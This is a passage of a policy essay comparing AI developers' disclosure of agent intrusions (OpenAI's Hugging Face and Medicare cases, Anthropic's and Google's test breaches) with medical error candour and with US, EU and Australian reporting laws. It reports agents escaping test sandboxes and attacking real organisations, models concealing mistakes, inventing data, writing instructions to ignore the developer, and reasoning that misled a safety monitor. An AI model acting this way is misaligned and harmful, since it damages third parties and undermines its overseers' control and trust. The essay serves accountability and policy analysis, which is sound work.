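OpenAI was much quicker in the Hugging Face case. Its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of how well they could hack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it discovered the connection on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

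Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff began reading on 23 July and had found three intrusions by the next day. An outside firm, Irregular, had helped build tests in which models attacked made-up companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the models did have access and attacked three real organisations. Anthropic notified all three on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

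The table gives the dates for these cases.

| Incident | Agents acted | Developer identified it | Developer notified those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

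The time between identifying an intrusion and notifying the victim ranges from less than a day to about four weeks. The difference may partly reflect circumstances rather than candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it. Anthropic had three victims to contact, while OpenAI's wider review covered billions of runs. Still, Anthropic's case shows that a developer can notify unsuspecting organisations within three days.

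Anthropic disclosed quickly but had to correct its account. In a later assessment, it disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It found this one in August while gathering records for outside investigators, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it attributes the overconfident first account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Both companies revised something they had first told people, but Anthropic's victims had been able to start repairs within days of the discovery.

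The dates also start only once a developer has noticed an incident and can decide whether to disclose it, which can take a long time. OpenAI acknowledges that signals before the Hugging Face attack could have led it to respond sooner. In May, one of its teams saw agents communicating in unplanned ways and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they shut it down and blocked the routes they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

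Nothing in this account suggests that anyone hid those signals. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding did not see the significance of the agents' communications. The problem went unrecognised, like much of the harm that hospital staff left out of their reports.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attack. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on their work. OpenAI shared more than a thousand full transcripts and invited the team back twice when it asked for more. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

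The terms left OpenAI with a good deal of control. It set the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only that week. The earlier events in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident were out of scope. We therefore can't learn from the investigation whether staff should have raised the alarm in May or June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR stated at the front that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

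METR disclosed in a footnote that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive findings. Anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate it will feel this pressure, and METR deserves credit for telling readers. Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR, which lasts at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

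### "This was not misalignment"

The clearest AI version of "I don't know that this really was an error" comes from Google. In May 2026 its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test that Irregular was running. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports by the Journal and The Verge. Google's stated reason was that it did not consider the episode misalignment. It called the episode "mistaken identity" because the model had taken the websites for part of the test. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three cases and "acted appropriately".

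Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months. They are presumably counting from when Google learned of the intrusions, since the test took place in May and the news came out in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. The criticism is about what Google told the public. Whether a developer has told the companies whose sites its model entered is a separate question, and it matters more to those companies.

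Google's description may well be accurate, since "misaligned" doesn't quite fit a model that mistakes a real website for a practice target and stops when it finds out. But whether the model was misaligned only concerns the cause, and the three companies would need to know that their security had been breached whether the cause was a badly trained model, a badly built test or a human intruder. Similarly, Banja's anaesthetist could have been right that nobody had proved why the patient's brain was damaged, but the family would still have needed to hear that the ventilator was off.

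The model's good conduct at the end does not make this a non-event either. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered. AHRQ might count that as a near miss, like the refused pill, but it would be an incident by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's definition, because Gemini had reached three companies.

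Other developers have also relied on categories, though not as a reason for silence. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and listed this among the ways they differed from OpenAI's. But in a later assessment it found that the models had behaved recklessly, and called one case especially concerning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* likewise explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. Both companies disclosed their incidents before settling the question, so their milder first diagnoses left nobody uninformed. A developer that disclosed only what it had diagnosed as misalignment would have stayed silent in both cases, at least at first.

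AI developers can also present a mistake as a rare complication. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". By 6 October it had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents. Most of those cases must have been less serious, since OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the worst it has found. But given how many organisations it notified, agents acting outside their instructions seem to have been a more common problem than the August wording implied.

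### Blaming the test, the partner or the model

AI developers can point to the firm that built the test, much as Banja's surgeon pointed to the nurse who miscounted the sponges. Kerns describes the Gemini test as apparently misconfigured, and Anthropic explained at length that neither it nor Irregular had known its models could reach the internet. These facts are relevant, and other companies that use outside testers can learn from them. Anthropic added that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, which is close to Banja's advice that doctors admit errors on behalf of the hospital.

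Kwon told the Australian committee that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites against AI agents. The advice is sound, and Kwon also admitted plainly that OpenAI's response was not good enough. Without that admission, Kwon would have seemed to be blaming the organisations, like a doctor telling Mrs. Jones that her mother should have checked the syringe.

No developer is on record as having stayed silent because another party was at fault, but developers could use this excuse. When a developer, a testing firm and a cloud provider all played a part in an intrusion, each can assume another will contact the victim. Each might also keep quiet to protect a business partner, as the interns in Lane and Roberts's study did to protect colleagues.

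Developers can also blame the model, an excuse with no close parallel on a hospital ward. OpenAI's first public comment on the Medicare case was that "our models took actions we did not intend". This is true, and it is useful to know that no employee ordered the intrusion. But a model is a product that the company trained, equipped and set to work, so blaming it does not shift responsibility as saying "the nurse misread the order" might.

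A developer may also be tempted to explain an incident by the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. A hospital would make the same mistake if it investigated the insulin death by asking only the doctor who ordered the dose. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by what the models had written about being in a simulation, but it has since said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When its researchers edited the record of the most serious case to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its new automated monitors would have missed this case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

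### Playing down the harm

Each of these disclosures includes some reassurance. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened medical records in Australia, and reported that the Hugging Face attack had not affected its own customers' data. Google stressed that its model had stopped. Victims want this information, so it belongs in any notice. AI developers could also use "it wasn't all that bad" as a reason not to disclose an incident at all, but there is no documented case of this.

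A developer is poorly placed to judge the harm from an incident alone. It can see from its logs which files an agent opened, but the owner of the files knows what they were for and who else's safety depends on them. Harm can also vary widely within one batch of incidents, as it did in Anthropic's. In one, an agent reached a database and extracted several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, software that the agent had published ran on 15 real systems belonging to people it had never set out to attack.

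A developer could also use doubt about cause as an excuse, though none of these cases documents one doing so. Suppose that the payroll supplier's bank details turn up for sale a month after an agent entered its database. The developer could truthfully say that other intruders might have taken them. OpenAI settled this kind of doubt by contacting Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored, and told the company so that it could change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them after an attack on its own systems, and that it had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its investigation. Because each company held only part of the evidence, OpenAI might have waited a long time if it had waited until it was sure.

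### "The data was nearly public"

The nearest AI counterpart to "the patient was going to die anyway" is that the data was nearly public, or that any attacker could have got in. The best-known example came from the Australian government. According to Fortune, Marles called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive", said that it had since become public, and compared it to something behind a low fence. Marles did not conclude that the intrusion was acceptable, and the agent had still broken in without being asked to.

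OpenAI made related points about the smaller Australian cases in its apology. It said that the material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appeared to be publicly available, and that it was unclear how far the Victorian health department had meant its survey totals to be accessible. OpenAI had already told both bodies by then. The institute was the last of the four to hear, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI put it last because the data was public.

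Journalists and security experts raised a stronger version. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a part of the service that needed no login, so the agent may have followed the site's own directions. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. These doubts date from 25 September. Three days later, OpenAI stated that its model had gained non-public access, run commands and taken actions the company had not authorised. That statement answers much of the factual doubt, though people may still disagree about whether to call the incident a hack.

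Like the medical excuse, this one can mean several things. If the data was already public, an agent reading it made it no less secret. If the data was due for release later, the agent only obtained it early, much as an error may hasten a death that was coming soon. If the site was so poorly secured that someone would probably have broken in eventually, the developer can say that its agent was only the first to do so.

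The last version fails where the medical one does not, because a patient who has died faces no further risk, while a website that any attacker could enter remains at risk until somebody repairs it. The easier it was to get in, the sooner the owner needs to know, so ease of entry does not justify a developer's silence. Services Australia began its repairs in mid-September, about a month after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion, and others could have found the flaw in the meantime.

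A developer can properly claim that the data had little value once it has disclosed the intrusion. The low value may reduce the compensation it owes the data's owner, just as a poor prognosis may reduce what a hospital owes. Saying so may also reassure people who fear that a stranger has read their prescriptions.

### Excuses that fit AI less well

Some doctors say nothing because they think telling the family would do no good. No developer in these cases is on record as saying this about a victim, and it would be hard to argue. Mrs. Jones can't bring her mother back, but an organisation that learns of an intrusion can nearly always do something about it. Services Australia, for example, closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems once it understood what had happened.

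The kindest medical excuse, sparing a grieving family, has no close counterpart when the victim is a company or a government agency. A developer might say it wants to avoid alarming the public. That reason has the same weakness as the doctor's fear that a family "will not understand", because the developer would be deciding whether to disclose its own mistake. If an AI agent harmed individuals directly, for instance by exposing their medical records, the developer could claim to be sparing them distress, as doctors have done with families.

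A developer could also reason, like some of the doctors Lane and Roberts describe, that silence is honest until somebody asks. Google's disclosure came only after a newspaper asked, but that doesn't show that anyone at Google reasoned this way, and the company has given its own reason. Victims may not know there is anything to ask about; neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July knew, for example.

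Someone outside the developer sometimes learns of an incident first. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. An excuse from Anthropic could not have kept that event hidden.

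### Waiting until someone fixes the flaw

Disclosing an AI incident can help a stranger repeat it on purpose, a risk doctors rarely face when they tell a patient about an error. If an agent has broken in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a detailed public account could help criminals attack every other organisation that uses it. This is the best reason for delay that medicine lacks, and security researchers accepted it long before AI agents existed.

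This excuse passes on all three questions if a developer applies it narrowly. The delay can have a definite end, either when the software's maker releases a repair or at an agreed deadline. The maker or a national cybersecurity agency can judge whether the danger is real, so the developer need not judge its own case. And the developer can still privately notify those who have to act. OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, and the next day, 6 July, it reported the flaw they had exploited to the software's maker. It later worked with that company to check the repairs.

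Concern for security would not have justified the wait in Australia. The flaw was in Services Australia's own portal and only the agency could repair it, so security was a reason to tell the agency at once and the public later. OpenAI has not claimed that security justified the wait. Kwon told the committee that the company wanted more facts, and did not mention being afraid of helping attackers.

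Victims may also want to delay publicity. According to documents tabled in parliament, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A victim's request is a better reason to postpone an announcement than the developer's own preference, because the victim bears most of the risk. But officials may also want a delay because a weak website embarrasses them, and a delay with no end date would leave the portal's other users uninformed.

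Anthropic gave another reason that doctors would recognise as confidentiality. It withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked, and promised to publish more when it could, without setting a date. But it had already notified the organisations and published a description of each incident, and it planned to give METR all the transcripts so that someone outside the company could check what the public couldn't see. OpenAI similarly withheld the name of one affected company, calling it "Organization 1" in its report.

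Trade secrecy is harder to defend as an excuse. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning and removed some figures. A hospital explaining an insulin overdose has no secret method to protect. A trade secret may also have no end date, and the company that owns it decides what it covers. In this case, the restriction was easier to accept because METR could tell readers where it had paraphrased and whether anything important was missing. Trade secrecy would not justify concealing an intrusion from the organisation that suffered it.

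Developers can also say that the search takes time. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of records, enough to fill roughly 50,000 one-terabyte disks. A search that large explains why a company might find a June intrusion only in August. It is a weaker reason to delay telling a victim the company has already identified, because that victim gains nothing by waiting for the rest of the search. Anthropic notified the three organisations it had found in July before it searched the transcripts that revealed the fourth intrusion.

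## What must AI developers report, and what do the rules let them leave out?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on reporting AI incidents. State officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI notified the European Union, but lawyers still disagree about whether it was required to.

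A reporting threshold is how serious an incident must be before the law requires someone to report it. England's duty of candour sets its threshold at moderate harm to one patient, and staff can avoid the duty by grading the harm lower. American state laws on AI set the threshold much higher. With one narrow exception, they require a report only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the damage is enormous. These laws therefore let developers leave out most break-ins by AI agents.

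### The rules in December 2026

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm, although members of Congress have introduced bills (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

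The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act. The state details come from the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU details come mainly from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

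| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
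| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | The same | The same | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | – |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
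| What the state publishes | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | – |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, whether a developer must report depends on how much computing it used to train a model. A developer whose model reached the same abilities with less computing would not have to report, though California and Illinois encourage it to. All three states can fine only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller developer of a very large model must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

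The reports can be short. A developer gives the date, a plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. It doesn't need to finish its investigation before reporting, and can send an amended report when it learns more.

The public will see little of what developers report, because the states exempt even the most serious reports from their public-records laws and plan to release only anonymous totals. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, was willing to let the public see hospitals' reports of deaths and serious harm. The states also don't require developers to report near misses. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta judged that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition, so California's first yearly summary may have little in it.

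The penalties are large compared with the £1,600 that University Hospitals Plymouth paid for breaking the duty of candour, but they are not large for the companies concerned. OpenAI was spending $1 million every two days just on the computing needed to search its old records. An EU fine could be much larger, up to €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion.

### "No serious harm resulted"

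California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, which New York and Illinois copy. Three of them apply only if harm occurs. A developer must report if someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights and this leads to death or bodily injury. It must also report if it loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. Third, it must report harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes about. The laws define this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

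In the Hugging Face breach, agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of conduct, but the breach doesn't appear to have done enough harm to qualify. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion. The laws also exclude losses in the value of shares, so even a $1 billion fall in a victim's market value wouldn't count.

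The fourth part of the definition doesn't require a victim. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, but a model can find a gap in a sandbox without deceiving anyone. To report the breach under this part, OpenAI would have had to decide that its agents had deceived it and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

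Some less famous incidents may fit this part better. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six that OpenAI first made public in September 2026. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. This looks like deception aimed at OpenAI. But OpenAI, which would be the first to judge, could reasonably answer that inventing figures for a spreadsheet doesn't make the deaths of 50 people more likely.

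So in all three states, a developer can usually justify not reporting an incident on the grounds that no serious harm resulted. Doctors had to persuade themselves that an overdose of heparin was harmless, but a developer whose agent has broken into a database can cite the definition. Suppose an agent breaks into the payroll supplier's database and copies the bank details of 10,000 employees. None of the three laws requires a report unless thieves use the details to steal more than $1 billion, or the model deceived its developer in the way described above.

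California's legislators set a high threshold to learn of the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies. An emergency agency with a few specialists also can't study every odd request that an agent sends to a website. But a rule that applies only after a catastrophe gives officials little chance to prevent one, so GovAI wants the rule to cover near misses.

The definition of catastrophic risk also allows two other excuses. It leaves out information from a model if the public can already get it in much the same form elsewhere. This limit is sensible for textbook chemistry, for example, but it resembles the argument that the Medicare data was nearly public. The definition also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer could use this to blame a customer's program. New York's law also lets a large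 developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. That may be a fair defence against a claim for damages, but it doesn't excuse the developer from reporting.

### "It happened in testing"

The state laws apply to a model from the moment its training begins, even if the company never releases it, so "we never released that model" is no defence in California and will not be one in New York or Illinois. The reporting form must include a question about whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

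The rules exempt a model's deception from reporting if it occurs during an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. Researchers give models chances to deceive them, and they might run fewer such tests if they had to report every time a model did so. But OpenAI's test measured how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exemption probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. That breach fell below the reporting threshold because it caused no serious harm.

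Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. But The Next Web points out that the relevant duties in the AI Act begin only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. The agent in the Medicare portal also ran on an experimental model. The EU's rules may therefore require developers to report many intrusions that cause no serious harm, but let them leave out intrusions that happen during testing.

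### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

Lawyers also disagree about which harms must be reported. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach, which caused none of these harms. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but that developers might not have to report future incidents.

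The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has begun to act while lawyers still disagree. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered.

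These are requests for information, not formal proceedings against either company. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. It can request documents, demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta mentioned no finding or fine. Lawyers were still disputing how far the Act reaches when Constantin (2026) covered the inquiry in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

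If the office decides that the Act does not cover unreleased models, developers can lawfully leave some of their worst incidents unreported to it. If it decides that the Act does cover them, a company may challenge the decision in court. OpenAI notified the office without a clear duty to do so, which gave officials something to investigate. A developer that relied on the narrower reading and did not report might have attracted less attention, at least until someone else discovered the incident.

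### "We are still finding out what happened"

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from the day they discover it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that this means an incident that has definitely taken place. The 15 days don't begin while a developer is still unsure and investigating. New York and Illinois count their deadlines from the point when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

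Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient in intensive care dies that night. In California, the developer could argue that the patient was very ill and might have died anyway, so it had not yet discovered a loss of control "causing death". In New York, it would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe that the failure contributed to the death. It could still dispute the cause later in an amended report.

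A shorter deadline helps only if the incident meets the definition. Neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline would have applied to the Medicare intrusion, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. If the deadlines had applied from that day, they would have expired on 27 August and 15 August, well before Services Australia received its email on 10 September. New York's version mostly stops developers from delaying a report because they want more facts, but only for incidents so serious that they would be hard to hide.

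The EU's phrase "without undue delay" is more flexible and therefore harder to enforce. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, by which time its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was undue. The Next Web also notes that nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither of the code's fixed deadlines clearly applied.

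The wiki case also showed that if the duty to report starts with "discovery" or "belief", it doesn't cover a developer that never looked, whatever the deadline. Outside researchers found the agents' posts before OpenAI or the AI Office did. American hospitals had reporting systems too, and their staff still didn't report most of the harm.

### Nobody has to tell the victim

The state laws require developers to report incidents to the government, but not to disclose them to those affected. Under SB 53, a developer sends a form to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government. Neither SB 53 nor the laws in New York and Illinois require the developer to contact the company whose systems its agent entered.

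Other American laws sometimes fill this gap. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 states make companies notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If an agent copied bank details from the payroll supplier, the employees would probably have a right to know. But the supplier would often be the one required to tell them, and it can't if the developer hasn't told it about the break-in. These laws also don't help an organisation that loses only internal files, or one whose website has a flaw that another intruder could use.

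Securities and Exchange Commission rules also require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. For the largest incidents, these companies cannot wait until they finish investigating. But the rules let them leave out an incident on the grounds that it will not affect their financial results, which may well be true of a break-in that matters a great deal to a small victim.

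The states also prohibit developers from making false or misleading statements to the public about catastrophic risks from their models, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. This could stop a company from denying a serious incident, but the company could still say nothing about a lesser one.

### Protection for employees who report

An employee may be the only person who knows that a developer has wrongly decided not to report something. In England, a nurse in that position can cite the duty of candour to her manager. Employees of AI developers have different rights in each of the three American states.

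California protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for raising a concern with the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who has the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order temporary protection during the case and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

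Large developers must also set up a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians can't guarantee as much, but they are open to all staff.

SB 53's reporting threshold limits what employees can safely report as well as what the company must. An engineer who comes across an intrusion while repairing a database might not be a covered employee under the law. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but a company doesn't violate SB 53 by staying silent about an incident below the threshold. An employee who thought in July that OpenAI should report the Hugging Face breach to the state would therefore have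 had to argue that it revealed a catastrophic danger.

The list of protected recipients also leaves out the victim. If an OpenAI employee had emailed Services Australia in August without permission, this part of the law would not have protected them, and OpenAI could have called the email a breach of confidence.

Illinois copies most of these protections and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and legal fees, so employees there would have to look to other laws for them. New York requires faster reports than California but gives less help to employees, the people most likely to notice a missing report. Its final act dropped the whistleblower section that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so employees have to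 rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's own process covers many more incidents than these laws do. Under the procedure it announced on 16 September 2026, any employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. Safety and alignment staff then decide how to handle it. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

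OpenAI's disclosure process handles incidents that caused no serious harm much better than the law does. OpenAI says the process favours openness even when an incident's importance is uncertain. Of the six incidents it published on the same day, two involved models uploading files to public websites without asking the user. None of the six would clearly have met California's definition of a reportable incident. However, the earliest dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard about it.

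The process is weakest in cases like the Medicare intrusion. Fried and Sabin report that the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties, and in those cases a victim may need to be told so it can change its passwords. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would address the problem Kwon admitted, that the company waited too long for facts. But it doesn't have to publish one, and it can postpone the details for legal or security reasons. The deadlines are also for telling the public, and an agency with a flaw in its website needs to be told privately long before then.

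Everyone who judges these cases works for OpenAI, including the leaders who hear appeals. A published deadline may at least help an employee who wants to insist on disclosure. But if the company ignores the deadline, it may face only embarrassment. That could change if OpenAI wrote the process into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework.

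Audits could check some of this. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta list the accord among the industry's steps towards governing itself and say it commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits. An auditor might find an incident that a developer had missed or played down, but agreeing to audits does not by itself commit the developer to telling victims what the auditor finds.

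Illinois will make a similar promise a legal requirement from 2028. Large developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish its report with only limited redactions. The auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The audit covers the developer's safety framework and public statements about its models, but not the law's separate section on incident reports. However, the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could at least ask how staff decide that an incident doesn't qualify.

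### Australia's plan

Australia may go further, because the incident that prompted its plan did little measurable harm. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended looking for ways to protect companies that promptly report incidents or near misses. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

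If Parliament passed a duty to report misaligned behaviour, developers could no longer leave out an incident on the grounds that "no serious harm resulted". Google might still argue that its model's intrusions were a case of mistaken identity and not misalignment, although a separate duty to report agents' cyber incidents would probably cover them. The review also asked officials to consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. That could make developers more careful, but it could also give their lawyers a new reason to advise against disclosing incidents.

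None of this is law yet, and the word "consider" commits the government to very little. Albanese called the Medicare intrusion minor in terms of personal privacy, but also serious. When reporters asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

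## Which medical remedies would work on AI developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that they would welcome a duty to report AI incidents, according to Information Age. Such a duty is only one of the remedies hospitals have tried, and each depended on conditions that AI companies may not share. A duty to tell the affected organisation and searches of records for unreported incidents look likely to work well on AI developers. Offers of payment, confidential reporting and protection from punishment would probably achieve less for now, mainly because developers have so little to fear from staying silent.

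### A duty to tell the organisation affected

England's duty of candour relies on the hospital knowing which patient it harmed and how to reach the family. AI developers can usually meet that condition, because an agent's logs record which systems it entered.

A legal duty to disclose may be needed even more for AI than for medicine. People who urge doctors to be honest often add that the truth will come out anyway, and that the family will be angrier if it hears from somebody else. That argument has some force in a hospital, where relatives know that the patient died and another doctor may read the chart. It is much weaker when an agent has broken into a website and left few traces. Jason Kwon of OpenAI agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without the company's email. A developer acting only in its own interests could expect many intrusions to stay hidden.

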